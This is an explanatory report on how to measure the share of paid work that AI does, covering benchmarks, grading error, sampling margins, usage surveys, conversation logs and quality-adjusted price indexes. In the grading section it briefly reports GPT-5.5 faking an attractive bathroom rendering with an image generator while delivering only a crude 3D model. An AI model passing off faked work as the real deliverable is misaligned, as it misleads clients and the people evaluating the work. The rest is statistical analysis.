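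Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full ability, and simple changes can make a large difference. In OpenAI's first GDPval experiments, GPT-5 left stray black squares in more than half of the PDF files it produced. A prompt telling it to check its work, including by looking at images of the finished pages, eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Testing without that prompt had therefore understated GPT-5's ability to produce clean documents.

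A low score can still reflect poor tools rather than a weak model. RLI's Linux desktop can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so models have to use free alternatives that many professionals would avoid. Brand and Burnham suspect that APEX-Agents also understates what models can do, because it makes them manage 79 unfamiliar tools when an ordinary coding agent would probably do better.

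If a definition has a cost limit, as Karnofsky's does, spending more on each attempt makes that limit harder to meet. The typical RLI project cost the client $200. A model that used its whole $150 budget on such a project would save a quarter of the price, before the cost of checking the result. The automation rate doesn't account for cost, so an analyst applying a cost limit would need to exclude successes that cost more than the freelancer charged.

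### Errors in grading

Human grading is slow and expensive. Each comparison on GDPval's public tasks took an expert more than an hour on average, and each model needed nine comparisons per task. One way to save time and money is to have another AI system do the grading.

The Center for AI Safety tried this on RLI. It built an automated judge that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted the judge's pass mark until its overall pass rate on several older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3 percent. On newer models, the two no longer agreed:

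| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Judge ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

For GPT-5.5, these rates mean that people passed 15 projects and the judge passed 43, so at least 28 of the judge's passes were wrong. Matching the overall rates on older models had made the totals agree, but it had not made the individual verdicts reliable.

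The Center for AI Safety thinks that the judge, like the models it grades, fails because it isn't good enough at operating professional software. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and faked the attractive picture with an image generator, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file. Models have since improved at this kind of work, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model set a new state of the art in using computers and browsers. A judge built on it might do better, but it would still need checking against people for each new generation of models. The existing judge ranked models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for showing which model is better, but it can't show whether one has reached 50 percent.

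Grading errors distort the measured pass rate most when few deliverables deserve to pass. Suppose the true rate is 5 percent and the grader misjudges one in ten good deliverables and one in ten bad ones. It passes nine tenths of the good work, which is 4.5 percent of the total, and one tenth of the bad work, which is 9.5 percent. The measured rate is 14 percent, almost three times the true one. At a true rate of 50 percent, the same errors would cancel out. This helps when measuring a threshold of one half, but only if the grader rejects good work as often as it accepts bad work. The RLI judge clearly leaned towards accepting.

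Human graders aren't perfectly reliable. On GDPval, two human experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time. The versions were unlabelled, but some experts could have guessed which came from AI because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. AI's scores would be too low if graders marked down work they recognised as AI-written, or too high if neat formatting impressed them.

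RLI's evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence that they would agree on which projects deserve to pass. The figure probably dates from the launch, when about 97 or 98 percent of projects failed. Two evaluators who each passed 3 percent of projects at random would agree 94 percent of the time, almost always on a failure. Agreement on which projects should pass becomes more important as scores rise. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, part of a collection in which Epoch grades benchmark quality, rates RLI as "Not enough info".

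### Errors from a small sample

Even a perfect grader would leave some uncertainty, because a different set of 240 projects would have given a different score. If *p* is the score and *n* the number of tasks, and the tasks are a random sample, the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For Fable 5, *p* is 0.158 and *n* is 240. The margin is 4.6 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 11 to 20 percent. The margin is widest at 50 percent, at about 6 points, so AI would have to score about 56 percent on RLI to show that it had passed one half, even for this kind of work.

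The number of successful projects has risen from 6 at launch to 38, which is far too large an increase to be luck. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are only five projects apart, and a new sample could easily reverse their order. Scale Labs publishes no confidence interval for the automation rate, so readers have to estimate the uncertainty themselves.

The other tests have the same problem. If GDPval's 74 percent comes from the 220 public tasks, its margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because tasks from the same occupation tend to be similar, so five accounting tasks provide less information than five tasks from different fields. Chance could affect Epoch's result the most, because it used only 11 tasks. An AI that could do 24 percent of such work acceptably would still fail all 11 about one time in twenty.

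Weighting tasks by hours or pay, which a share of work requires, makes the margin much wider. On RLI, the median project took 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9, because a few projects were very long. Those few would dominate a score weighted by hours. The Center for AI Safety says that the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for quantities with a few very large values. For such a distribution, weighting by hours divides the effective number of projects by the square of the mean over the median:

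(28.9 / 11.5)² ≈ 6.3

The score from the 240 projects would then be about as precise as one from 38 equally weighted projects, and the margin of error at a score of 50 percent would grow from 6 to 16 percentage points.

These margins do not account for how the researchers chose the tasks. The RLI excludes projects that need physical labour, direct contact with the client or a long wait for results, such as improving a website's search ranking, and it covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. A larger sample chosen by the same rules would reduce the margins but still cover the same narrow range of work.

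### What a claim about "most" work would need

GDPval has the widest coverage of the four tests. Workers in its 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, but American wages total a little over $10 trillion, so about 70 percent of pay goes to occupations that GDPval doesn't cover. Suppose AI could do 74 percent of the work in the 44 occupations, measured by pay. Its share of all paid work would then be about 22 percent if it could do none of the work in other occupations, and about 92 percent if it could do all of it. Both extremes are implausible, but GDPval's results don't show where between them the share would fall.

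Even the 22 percent figure depends on the assumption that success on test tasks carries over to whole jobs, which may well be false. GDPval's designers gave models the full context for each task and excluded work that requires talking to other people, using a company's own software or handling personal data. When they gave models less context, the scores fell. In an ordinary job, finding out what the client or manager wants can be a large part of the work. If models score highly on these tests, Brand and Burnham expect professionals to spend more of their time delegating and checking, with AI assisting on separate tasks rather than replacing the whole job.

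Checking alone can use up much of the saving. One way of working that OpenAI considered is for an expert to try the model first and do the task personally if the result isn't good enough. If checking takes *c* hours, the task takes a person *h* hours, and the model succeeds with probability *p*, the expected human time is:

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

If checking the AI's work takes one hour and the AI succeeds 74 percent of the time, an expert spends an average of 2.8 hours on a seven-hour task, saving about 60 percent of the time. With the same hour of checking and Fable 5's success rate on RLI, the expert still spends 25.3 of the original 28.9 hours on an average project, saving about 12 percent. A definition that counts only what AI completes without a person doing it should use these time savings, which are lower than the success rates.

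GDPval also has smaller flaws. More than half of its tasks rely on web research, and about 5 percent are set at a date that has since passed. One of these tasks is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened. These problems will grow as the tasks age, which matters for a definition that depends on comparable measurements over many years.

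A test would have to sample the whole wage bill to support a claim about most work. Researchers could draw dollars of pay at random, find out what work each dollar paid for, and test AI on that work. Well-paid work would come up more often, in proportion to its pay, so every draw could count equally. This avoids the wide margins of error that come from weighting the results afterwards. The sample would have to include physical work, counted as a failure if no machine could do it, as well as meetings, unclear instructions and whatever else people are paid to deal with.

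The closer the answer is to one half, the more tasks the sample needs. About 400 tasks would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, and 2,400 would give a margin of 2. If three people each spent an hour grading every task, 2,400 tasks would take 7,200 hours of grading per model. That is expensive, but a government or a large AI company could easily afford it. Getting access to the work would be harder, because much of it involves confidential information that employers wouldn't give to outside researchers.

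Epoch avoided that difficulty by testing AI on the organization's own work, using its systems and standards. The 11 tasks came from one office, so they provide almost no evidence about the wider economy, but the method is the most promising of the four. If several hundred employers, chosen at random in proportion to their payrolls, each ran such a test on a random sample of their own work, without dropping tasks that AI had already mastered, the results would give a real estimate of the share of paid work AI can do. Until someone does this, any claim that AI can do most economically valuable work is an extrapolation from a few hundred digital tasks.

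## Recording which work AI actually does

Showing that AI does a given share of work requires a record of which work AI did and which people did, and hardly any employer keeps one. Researchers instead survey firms and workers, classify people's conversations with chatbots, or examine company spending. These sources measure different things, and few measure hours of work.

### Asking firms and workers

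The main official source in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks, it asks roughly 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. Between 10 and 15 percent reply, according to Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a report for the think tank Economic Innovation Group. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share reporting AI use at 24.6 percent for 21 September to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025.

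The wording of the question greatly affects the answer. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". When it broadened the question to any business function, the share reporting AI use jumped from 10 to 17 percent. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that the wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" because of the September executive order. Anyone using these data to judge whether a threshold has been met would have to treat them as three separate series.

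A yes answer also doesn't show how much a firm uses AI. A company where one person used AI to draft one advert counts the same as a company that has handed all its customer service to AI. Weighting firms by employment helps a little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025 and that those firms employed 32 percent of workers, though many of those workers may never have used it.

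The bureau's occasional supplement comes closer to recording which work AI does. Goldschlag reports that 10 percent of the firms using AI said it replaced tasks that workers had done, and 71 percent of those said it replaced only a "small number". If 18 percent of firms use AI, about 1.8 percent of all firms have replaced any tasks with it, and at most about 0.5 percent have replaced more than a small number.

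Other surveys give very different totals. Goldschlag found estimates of the share of American businesses using AI in 2025 ranging from 9 to 78 percent. The highest comes from a survey of executives that also counts robots and self-driving vehicles. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from that survey in four countries, found that executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

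Surveys of workers show more AI use than surveys of firms. Allen (2026) estimates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. Some of them probably use it without their employer knowing. Very few surveys have asked people whether AI replaced a person, but a Census household survey did in June 2025, and 4.5 percent of adults said their household had used AI instead of hiring someone (USAFacts, *How many Americans are using AI*, 2026).

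| Source | What it counts | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census business survey | Firms using AI for anything | 24.6% | Sept–Oct 2026 |
| Census, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32% | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers using generative AI at work | 41% | Nov 2025 |
| Same survey, earlier wave | Working time that AI saved | 1.4% | Late 2024 |

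The last row comes closest to measuring a share of work. In late 2024, 27 percent of workers had used generative AI at work in the past week, but the time they estimated it saved them came to only 1.4 percent of all working hours. That figure is two years old and relies on workers' guesses, and the share is surely higher now. Still, it shows that the share of workers using AI can be much larger than the share of work AI does.

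### How one conversation becomes a statistic

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do. Since 2025, Anthropic has published an Economic Index that matches conversations with Claude to the tasks in O*NET. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) builds a public version from 3.2 million conversations that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. Its data cover only models from GPT-3.5 to o3-mini, so it describes an earlier period, but anyone can inspect its method.

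Suppose the office manager of a plumbing company gives an AI a list of unpaid invoices and asks for a polite reminder to each customer. The open-source index processes this conversation in five steps.

1. A language model decides whether the request relates to work. About 47 percent of the unique English conversations passed.
2. The model shortens the conversation to a single request, such as "write reminders about unpaid invoices".
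3. A second model compares the meaning of that request with every O*NET task and picks the three nearest. These might belong to a billing clerk, a debt collector and a secretary.
4. A third model removes any task whose core skill doesn't overlap with the request. Here all three could stay.
5. The index divides the conversation among the occupations that the remaining tasks belong to.

The index divides one conversation equally among the billing clerk, the debt collector and the secretary, and assigns none of it to the office manager. Of the 668,380 conversations that matched any task, 62 percent matched three, and the index contains about 1.67 million matches in total.

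Some matches are odd. Somerstep and colleagues found a surprising amount of use in protective services, which include police and security work. O*NET lists translation among that group's tasks, so people who asked ChatGPT to translate something added to the group's total.

Anthropic's index also records the task but not who does it. For its June report, Anthropic (2026) linked usage to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. Managers seem to use Claude mostly for other work, perhaps including tasks they would once have given to an assistant.

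The next judgement is whether AI did the work or helped. Anthropic calls a conversation automated if the user gives an instruction with little further input, or goes back and forth asking for changes, as in "make it more casual". Its "automation share" is the share of conversations that follow either pattern. This differs from the share of work automated because it leaves out all the work people do without Claude and anything they do after the conversation ends. The typical blog post takes 13 rounds of messages in an ordinary Claude chat and a single prompt in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, but the person who typed that prompt may have spent the next hour rewriting the post.

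Anthropic usually can't tell whether anyone used what Claude produces. Its classifier found an identifiable product, such as a document or an explanation, in 93 percent of ordinary Claude conversations, but a report that someone deletes looks the same as one that goes to a client. For its January report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude judge from each transcript whether it had succeeded. Claude also estimated how long a person would have needed without AI, according to a summary of that report, *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026). The number of hours replaced is therefore one model's estimate, since nobody timed the work.

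### Why a task in the logs isn't an automated task

Researchers often summarise the logs by counting the occupations in which AI is used for most tasks. Anthropic's first index found that AI was used for at least three quarters of tasks in about 4 percent of occupations. Somerstep and colleagues found 0.4 percent. The figures differ because the studies covered different users, used different matching methods, and set different minimums for how many conversations a task must appear in to count. Neither figure means that AI has automated three quarters of anyone's job.

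Take 100 bookkeepers who work 4,000 hours a week between them. Three of their four tasks appear in the logs.

| Task | Hours a week without AI | Share of this work tried with AI | Human time saved when they try it | Hours replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment reminders | 400 | 50% | 60% | 120 |
| Reconciling accounts | 2,000 | 10% | 20% | 40 |
| Monthly reports | 800 | 25% | 40% | 80 |
| Phone calls with suppliers | 800 | 0% | – | 0 |
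| Total | 4,000 | | | 240 |

AI use covers 75 percent of the tasks, but AI has replaced only 240 of 4,000 hours, or 6 percent. The calculation for each task is:

hours replaced = hours without AI × share tried with AI × share of human time saved

An analyst can't get any of these three numbers directly from the logs. The logs contain the conversations, but finding the share of times people tried the task with AI also requires knowing how often they did it without AI. Someone has to measure how long the task takes, and how much time people still spend writing prompts, checking results and redoing bad ones. The calculation also needs logs from all the AI companies. To get a share of wages, the analyst would then multiply the hours by pay.

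Counting conversations can mislead even about the mix of work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7 percent of researchers' Claude sessions but an estimated 27.6 percent of their working time. Sessions have also expanded from short chats to include agents working for hours, so the same number of sessions could represent far more work than a year ago.

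### When a person delegates and checks

Suppose a junior lawyer used to spend five hours reviewing a contract and a partner spent one hour checking the review. Now an AI system does the review and the partner spends 1.5 hours checking it. AI did all of the junior lawyer's work if the credit goes to whoever produced the review, but none of it if the credit goes to whoever is responsible for the result. If the measure is time, AI replaced 75 percent of the human work, because people now spend 1.5 hours on the contract instead of 6.

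Time is the best of the three rules for a definition based on work done without a person, but it requires knowing how long the job took before AI. Goldschlag warns that firms will find AI's effects harder to separate the longer they use it. After a few years, nobody may remember how long a contract review took by hand. A definition with a frozen base year therefore needs someone to time the tasks in that year.

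Anthropic is an extreme case. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. An hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, because it may include a day's worth of programming or a long wait for instructions. The ratio therefore doesn't show that AI does six sevenths of the company's work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) adds that employees spend about 22 percent of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier.

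Engineers there also now submit 5.1 times as many code changes each as in December 2025, according to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). An engineer who made 10 changes in a 40-hour week would now make 51. If the changes are equally useful, each one takes about 80 percent less human time, although the engineer still works 40 hours and payroll hasn't changed. A frozen basket would count AI's part in the original 10 changes but leave out the other 41, since nobody was doing that work in the base year.

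These figures need some caution because engineers didn't start using agents at random times, as the report notes, and code changes vary enormously in value. Anthropic also sells the agents, and Bot Mutiny notes that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the company's motives ahead of an expected stock market listing.

### When a new firm does the work

AI can also take over work without any firm moving tasks from its workers to AI. Suppose an accountancy firm's staff need 10 hours for each tax return, and a new competitor that uses AI needs 2.5 hours of human time and wins 40 percent of the market. Average human time per return then falls by 30 percent (0.4 × 75 percent). But if a survey asks both firms whether AI has replaced tasks their workers used to do, both can truthfully say no, because the old firm hasn't changed and the new one never had workers doing those tasks.

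Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, expect these two routes to look very different over time. In one of their numerical examples, a firm that employs both people and AI gradually cuts its human specialists to zero as the AI becomes more skilled. In another, people work in separate firms and keep their jobs until firms run entirely by AI become cheaper, at which point all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. The paper presents a model, not a forecast, but a survey that follows existing firms would miss most of the second case.

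Imas and colleagues cite evidence that startups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than others founded at the same time. Those startups may also produce less, so this alone doesn't show that AI does a quarter of the work. The comparison has to use hours worked per unit of output.

Reduced hiring creates a milder version of the same problem. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. If a company never fills a post, no employee can report having given that work to AI.

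### AI spending against payroll

Spending data might avoid these difficulties, since a new firm's accounts show what it pays for AI and for people. The best-known series comes from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI in September 2026. But this figure counts firms that pay any amount, and Ramp's customers aren't typical of American business.

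No regular published series seems to compare AI spending with payroll. The Census Bureau planned to ask about AI expenses in the 2025 round of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey, but by mid-2026 it had published results only for 2023. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers spending on AI as well as the percentage of staff who use it. The most direct evidence of substitution that Goldschlag cites is a study using Ramp's data, in which businesses that relied heavily on freelance platforms spent less on them as they spent more on AI.

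Even a complete series would be hard to interpret, because AI is often much cheaper than the people it replaces. Suppose a company pays 20 clerks $60,000 each, then replaces ten of them with AI that costs $30,000 a year in total. AI now does half the work but accounts for only $30,000 of a combined bill of $630,000, or 4.8 percent. Payroll per unit of output is more informative. It fell by half in this example and would fall similarly in the tax-return case, but it could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as outsourcing.

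### Proposals for better data

Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index, an idea from the policy group SeedAI. AI companies already count tokens, the small pieces of text that their models process and generate. Under the proposal, they would convert all use into a common unit and report totals by industry and region. The index would be quick to produce and would not require firms using AI to fill out new forms.

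Tokens are a poor measure of work, though. Anthropic found in June that conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. Conversations about better-paid work usually use more tokens, but there are many exceptions. New models may also need more or fewer tokens for the same job. The index could show where AI use is growing, but not what share of work that use covers.

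Goldschlag's report sets out the Economic Innovation Group's eleven-part programme, which relies mainly on existing government data. The Census Bureau would ask detailed questions about AI every year, and the Labor Department's monthly survey of job turnover would ask firms about AI use and possibly about hires and departures caused by it. Agencies would add occupations to the payroll records that states collect for unemployment insurance, then link those records to the firms that report using AI. AI companies would classify tasks by a shared method and let agencies match their business customers to official records. The linking matters most here because it would show whether firms that use AI employ fewer bookkeepers than similar firms that don't, and it could include new firms.

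Imas and colleagues want researchers to track each firm's AI spending against its payroll, and to include rented computing power when measuring a firm's size. They also want researchers to track the share of each market held by firms built around AI, and to follow individual workers as they move between employers.

Together, these proposals would require disclosures from both AI companies and their customers:

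| Who | What they would disclose | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Use by industry and region | Reveals market position; they may not know a customer's industry |
| AI companies | Names of business customers, to statistical agencies | Customer lists are trade secrets |
| AI companies | Tasks, classified by a shared method | Users' privacy; cost of changing systems |
| Employers | AI spending, and staff by occupation | Paperwork; reveals strategy |
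| Employers | Hires and layoffs caused by AI | Hard to know, and bad publicity |

No major AI company seems to have published a detailed response to these plans, so most of these objections are inferences. Brookings tries to address the privacy concern by having companies remove identities and combine the data before sharing it, under standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Goldschlag doubts that AI companies have the information to assign use to industries, and would rather have agencies do this under their own confidentiality rules. That seems better, since an agency could also combine several companies' data without revealing any company's data to its rivals. Companies currently choose what to publish and can stop at any time.

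Most of these plans don't measure the human time left in each task. Brookings comes closest, suggesting as a longer-term step that time-use surveys, in which people record how they spend their day, be expanded to separate work done with AI from work done without it. If a few thousand workers recorded their tasks, the time each one took and what they did with AI's output, their records would supply much of the data the bookkeeping example needs. The first round would have to come soon, while enough people still do the work without AI to provide a baseline.

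## Adjusting AI output for quality

A company that spends $1,000 a month on AI for two years may get far more work from it in the second, because the price of a given level of AI performance falls so quickly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of AI models. The price of a model about as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years. But developers didn't pay less per token on average, apparently because they kept moving to better models. Throughout 2025 they paid around $1 per million tokens sent to models and $2 to $4 per million tokens received.

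The same $1,000 could therefore buy a thousand times as much GPT-4-level text, or about the same amount of much better text. To turn spending into a quantity of AI output, a statistician has to decide how many pages of GPT-4-level text one page of the better text is worth.

### Matched models and hedonic regression

The simplest way to hold quality constant is to compare only identical products. A matched-model index tracks each product on sale in two consecutive periods and averages the price changes. This works if sellers cut the price of old products when better ones arrive. If they keep old prices the same and sell a better product at the same price, the index shows no change, although buyers get more for their money.

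Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor it launched in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch. It did so for only about 20 percent of those it launched from 2010 to 2012. Intel may have changed its pricing, or it may have kept list prices fixed while giving large customers secret discounts. In either case, the official matched-model price index almost stopped falling while processors kept improving.

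AI companies now price their models in much the same way. Demirer and colleagues found that makers of closed models, which customers can use only with the maker's permission, mostly kept each model at its launch price. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A matched-model index of Anthropic's prices would therefore have shown almost no change.

Hedonic regression avoids this problem by comparing different products through their characteristics. For two adjacent years, the equation is:

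ln *P* = *a* + *b*₁*X*₁ + *b*₂*X*₂ + … + *dD* + *e*

*P* is a product's price, and each *X* is a characteristic, such as a processor's speed. Each *b* is how much more buyers pay for one more unit of that characteristic. *D* is 1 in the second year and 0 in the first, so *d* is the change in price between the years for a product with the same characteristics. The last term, *e*, is the part of the price that the other terms don't explain.

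The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the American consumer price index (CPI), uses shirts to explain a related method, hedonic quality adjustment. In its *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI*, a $30 long-sleeved cotton shirt replaces a $20 short-sleeved shirt in mixed fabric. A regression gives coefficients of 0.15 for long sleeves and 0.25 for cotton, so the old shirt with both features would have cost 20 × e^(0.15 + 0.25), or $29.84. BLS would therefore record a price rise of 16 cents instead of $10.

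The same calculation works for AI. Demirer and colleagues regressed model prices on scores from the Intelligence Index, which combines eight tests, and found that each extra point was associated with a price about 3.9 percent higher. If a company replaces a model that scores 40 with one that scores 50, and charges $3 per million tokens for both, the better model would have cost 3 × e^(0.039 × 10), or about $4.43, at the old prices. The quality-adjusted price has therefore fallen by 32 percent. Other versions of the regression give coefficients from 0.029 to 0.052, which imply a fall of 25 to 41 percent. Test scores alone explain only a tenth of the variation in prices.

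The choice of characteristics can matter as much as the choice of method. Byrne and colleagues ran one set of regressions on technical specifications, such as clock speed, and another on how fast each processor completed standard tasks. These are the average yearly price changes they found:

| | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official matched-model index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
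| Hedonic, technical specifications | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Hedonic, performance on tasks | −42% | −46% | −42% |

After 2004, Intel could no longer raise clock speeds without overheating the chips, so it improved performance in other ways, such as putting several processing cores on each chip. The regression on specifications missed most of this improvement. A dollar bought about 1.3 times as much processing power in 2013 as in 2009 according to the official index, but almost nine times as much according to the performance index.

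Byrne and colleagues prefer the performance index because it measures what the user gets. For AI, model size is a technical specification and a test score measures performance, but most users want finished work, which a test score measures only indirectly.

### New products and chained indexes

Neither method helps if statisticians leave a product out. Mobile phones went on sale in the United States in 1983, and by the end of 1996 Americans were using about 42 million of them. NBER's *Ignoring Cell Phones Biases CPI Upward* puts spending on mobile service at about $24 billion a year, but BLS didn't plan to include it in the consumer price index until 1998 or 1999. Official telecommunications prices rose 1.02 percent a year from 1988. In *Cellular Telephone, New Products and the CPI*, Hausman estimated that including mobile phones would have shown prices falling 1.28 percent a year, a difference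 of 2.3 percentage points. The version published in 1999 lowered the estimated difference to between 0.8 and 1.9 points.

A price index could miss AI's effect in a similar way even if it included AI. Suppose someone used to pay an accountant $300 for a tax return and now pays an AI service $10. If the index tracks accountants' fees and AI subscriptions as separate products, and neither price changes, it shows no change, even though this person now pays 97 percent less for a tax return. This is the most important price change for measuring automation because it happens when AI takes over a person's work.

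Statisticians also have to combine many prices into one index. Suppose buyers use two AI models and spend $200 in each of two years:

| | Price, year 1 | Price, year 2 | Units bought, year 1 | Units bought, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | $1 | $0.10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Advanced model | $10 | $5 | 10 | 20 |

The first year's purchases would cost only $60 at the second year's prices, which is a fall of 70 percent. The second year's purchases would have cost $1,200 at the first year's prices, so by that comparison prices fell by 83 percent. A Fisher index takes the geometric mean of the two:

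√(60/200 × 200/1,200) ≈ 0.224

Prices have therefore fallen by 78 percent, so the same $200 buys about 4.5 times as much AI output. To measure real GDP, BEA links Fisher results like this one from period to period in a chained index.

### From electricity to AI output

The most ambitious attempt to adjust AI output for quality is *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), by the economists Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada. They estimated American AI output from 2023 to 2025 in six steps.

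1. **Electricity to computing hours.** They started with projections of how much electricity data centres use. Since each type of AI chip draws a known amount of power, they could convert electricity into hours of chip use.
2. **Computing hours to spending.** They multiplied the hours by the lowest contract price for renting each type of chip. This gave $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. These figures estimate what the computing would have cost to rent, not what anyone paid.
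3. **Use and training.** They assumed that half of the computing went to running models for users and half to training and research.
4. **Token prices.** Using the OpenRouter data, they found the cheapest model in each band of test scores and combined the price changes into a chained Fisher index. Prices fell by about 97 percent a year, so each dollar bought 35 times as many tokens.
5. **Longer answers.** Models' answers to test questions were getting about 2.2 times longer each year, so an answer used more tokens. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives about 16 times as much output per dollar, or a price fall of 94 percent a year.
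6. **Real output.** Spending on running models grew about 2.4 times in 2025. Multiplied by 16, this means about 39 times as much output. The output of training grew about ninefold, because physical computing tripled and better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of given performance by about two thirds.

They estimate that AI output, including both use and training, grew by 2,271 percent in 2025. Spending grew by 142 percent, so most of the estimated growth comes from the quality adjustment.

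They then converted output into "AI GDP". To define it, they imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories are on an island that imports electricity and human labour and exports AI services. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. Training counts as investment, as research does in ordinary national accounts. For 2025, in current prices, the calculation is:

| | $ billion |
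|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 109.6 |
| Sales of AI services | 164.4 |
| Data centre labour | −0.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

Korinek and McKelvey also assumed the figure for sales, which they set at the cost of the computing used to run models plus 50 percent. After adjusting each item for price changes, they found that real AI GDP grew by 2,600 percent in 2024 and 2,658 percent in 2025. In 2023 prices, it rose from $42 billion to $31.2 trillion in two years.

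### Why $31 trillion isn't a share of GDP

The Joint Economic Committee's *Q4 2025 GDP Update* (2026) puts American GDP at $31.5 trillion a year in current prices at the end of 2025. AI GDP of $251 billion is about 0.8 percent of that, but $31.2 trillion is 99 percent, so someone comparing the two figures could conclude that AI now produces almost everything in the American economy. Even more strangely, $31.2 trillion is 129 percent of official real GDP, which is $24.1 trillion.

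The $31.2 trillion is what AI output in 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices. People bought that much because it had become so cheap, and at 2023 prices they would have bought a tiny fraction of it.

The choice of price year is also arbitrary. These are the same estimates of real AI GDP, in billions of dollars, converted to the prices of each year:

| Prices of | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
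| 2023 | 42 | 1,132 | 31,213 |
| 2024 | 3.8 | 102 | 2,826 |
| 2025 | 0.3 | 9.1 | 251 |

The growth rates are the same in every row, but AI GDP in 2025 is $251 billion, $2.8 trillion or $31 trillion, depending on the row. Section 2's base-year weights fix the whole basket of work at one date, so the shares add up to 100 percent. Chained dollars are different. The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* explains that real GDP calculated with them generally doesn't equal the sum of its parts. For this reason, BEA's *Glossary* advises against using chained-dollar figures to calculate shares. BEA has also warned that these figures are especially misleading for products such as computers, whose prices have changed greatly relative to other prices.

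AI's share of the economy should therefore be calculated by dividing current-price figures, which gives 0.8 percent. Like the comparison of AI spending with payroll in Section 4, this is a share of money, not of work.

### How much the estimate depends on its assumptions

The token price index matters most, and other researchers have found very different rates of decline. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score fell on six tests. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, but the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year across all the scores Epoch examined. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found much slower declines, with the price of economy models halving every 1.1 years. Du groups models by market tier, which may not hold performance as constant as a fixed test score does.

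Putting these rates into Korinek and McKelvey's calculation, with the same growth in spending and the same correction for longer answers, gives the following results for the output from running models:

| Price series | Tokens per dollar, after a year | Answers per dollar, after a year | AI output in 2025 compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du, economy models | 1.9 times | 0.85 times | 2.1 times |
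| Epoch AI, slowest fall | 9 times | 4.1 times | 10 times |
| Korinek and McKelvey | 35 times | 16 times | 39 times |
| Epoch AI, fastest fall | 900 times | 409 times | 990 times |

With Du's rate, the longer answers more than cancel out the cheaper tokens, so AI output grows more slowly than spending.

Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain, but argue that growth would be extraordinary even if they had somewhat overstated the improvement. The table supports this argument, since output at least doubles in every row. But the range is far too wide to support a claim that depends on a particular growth rate.

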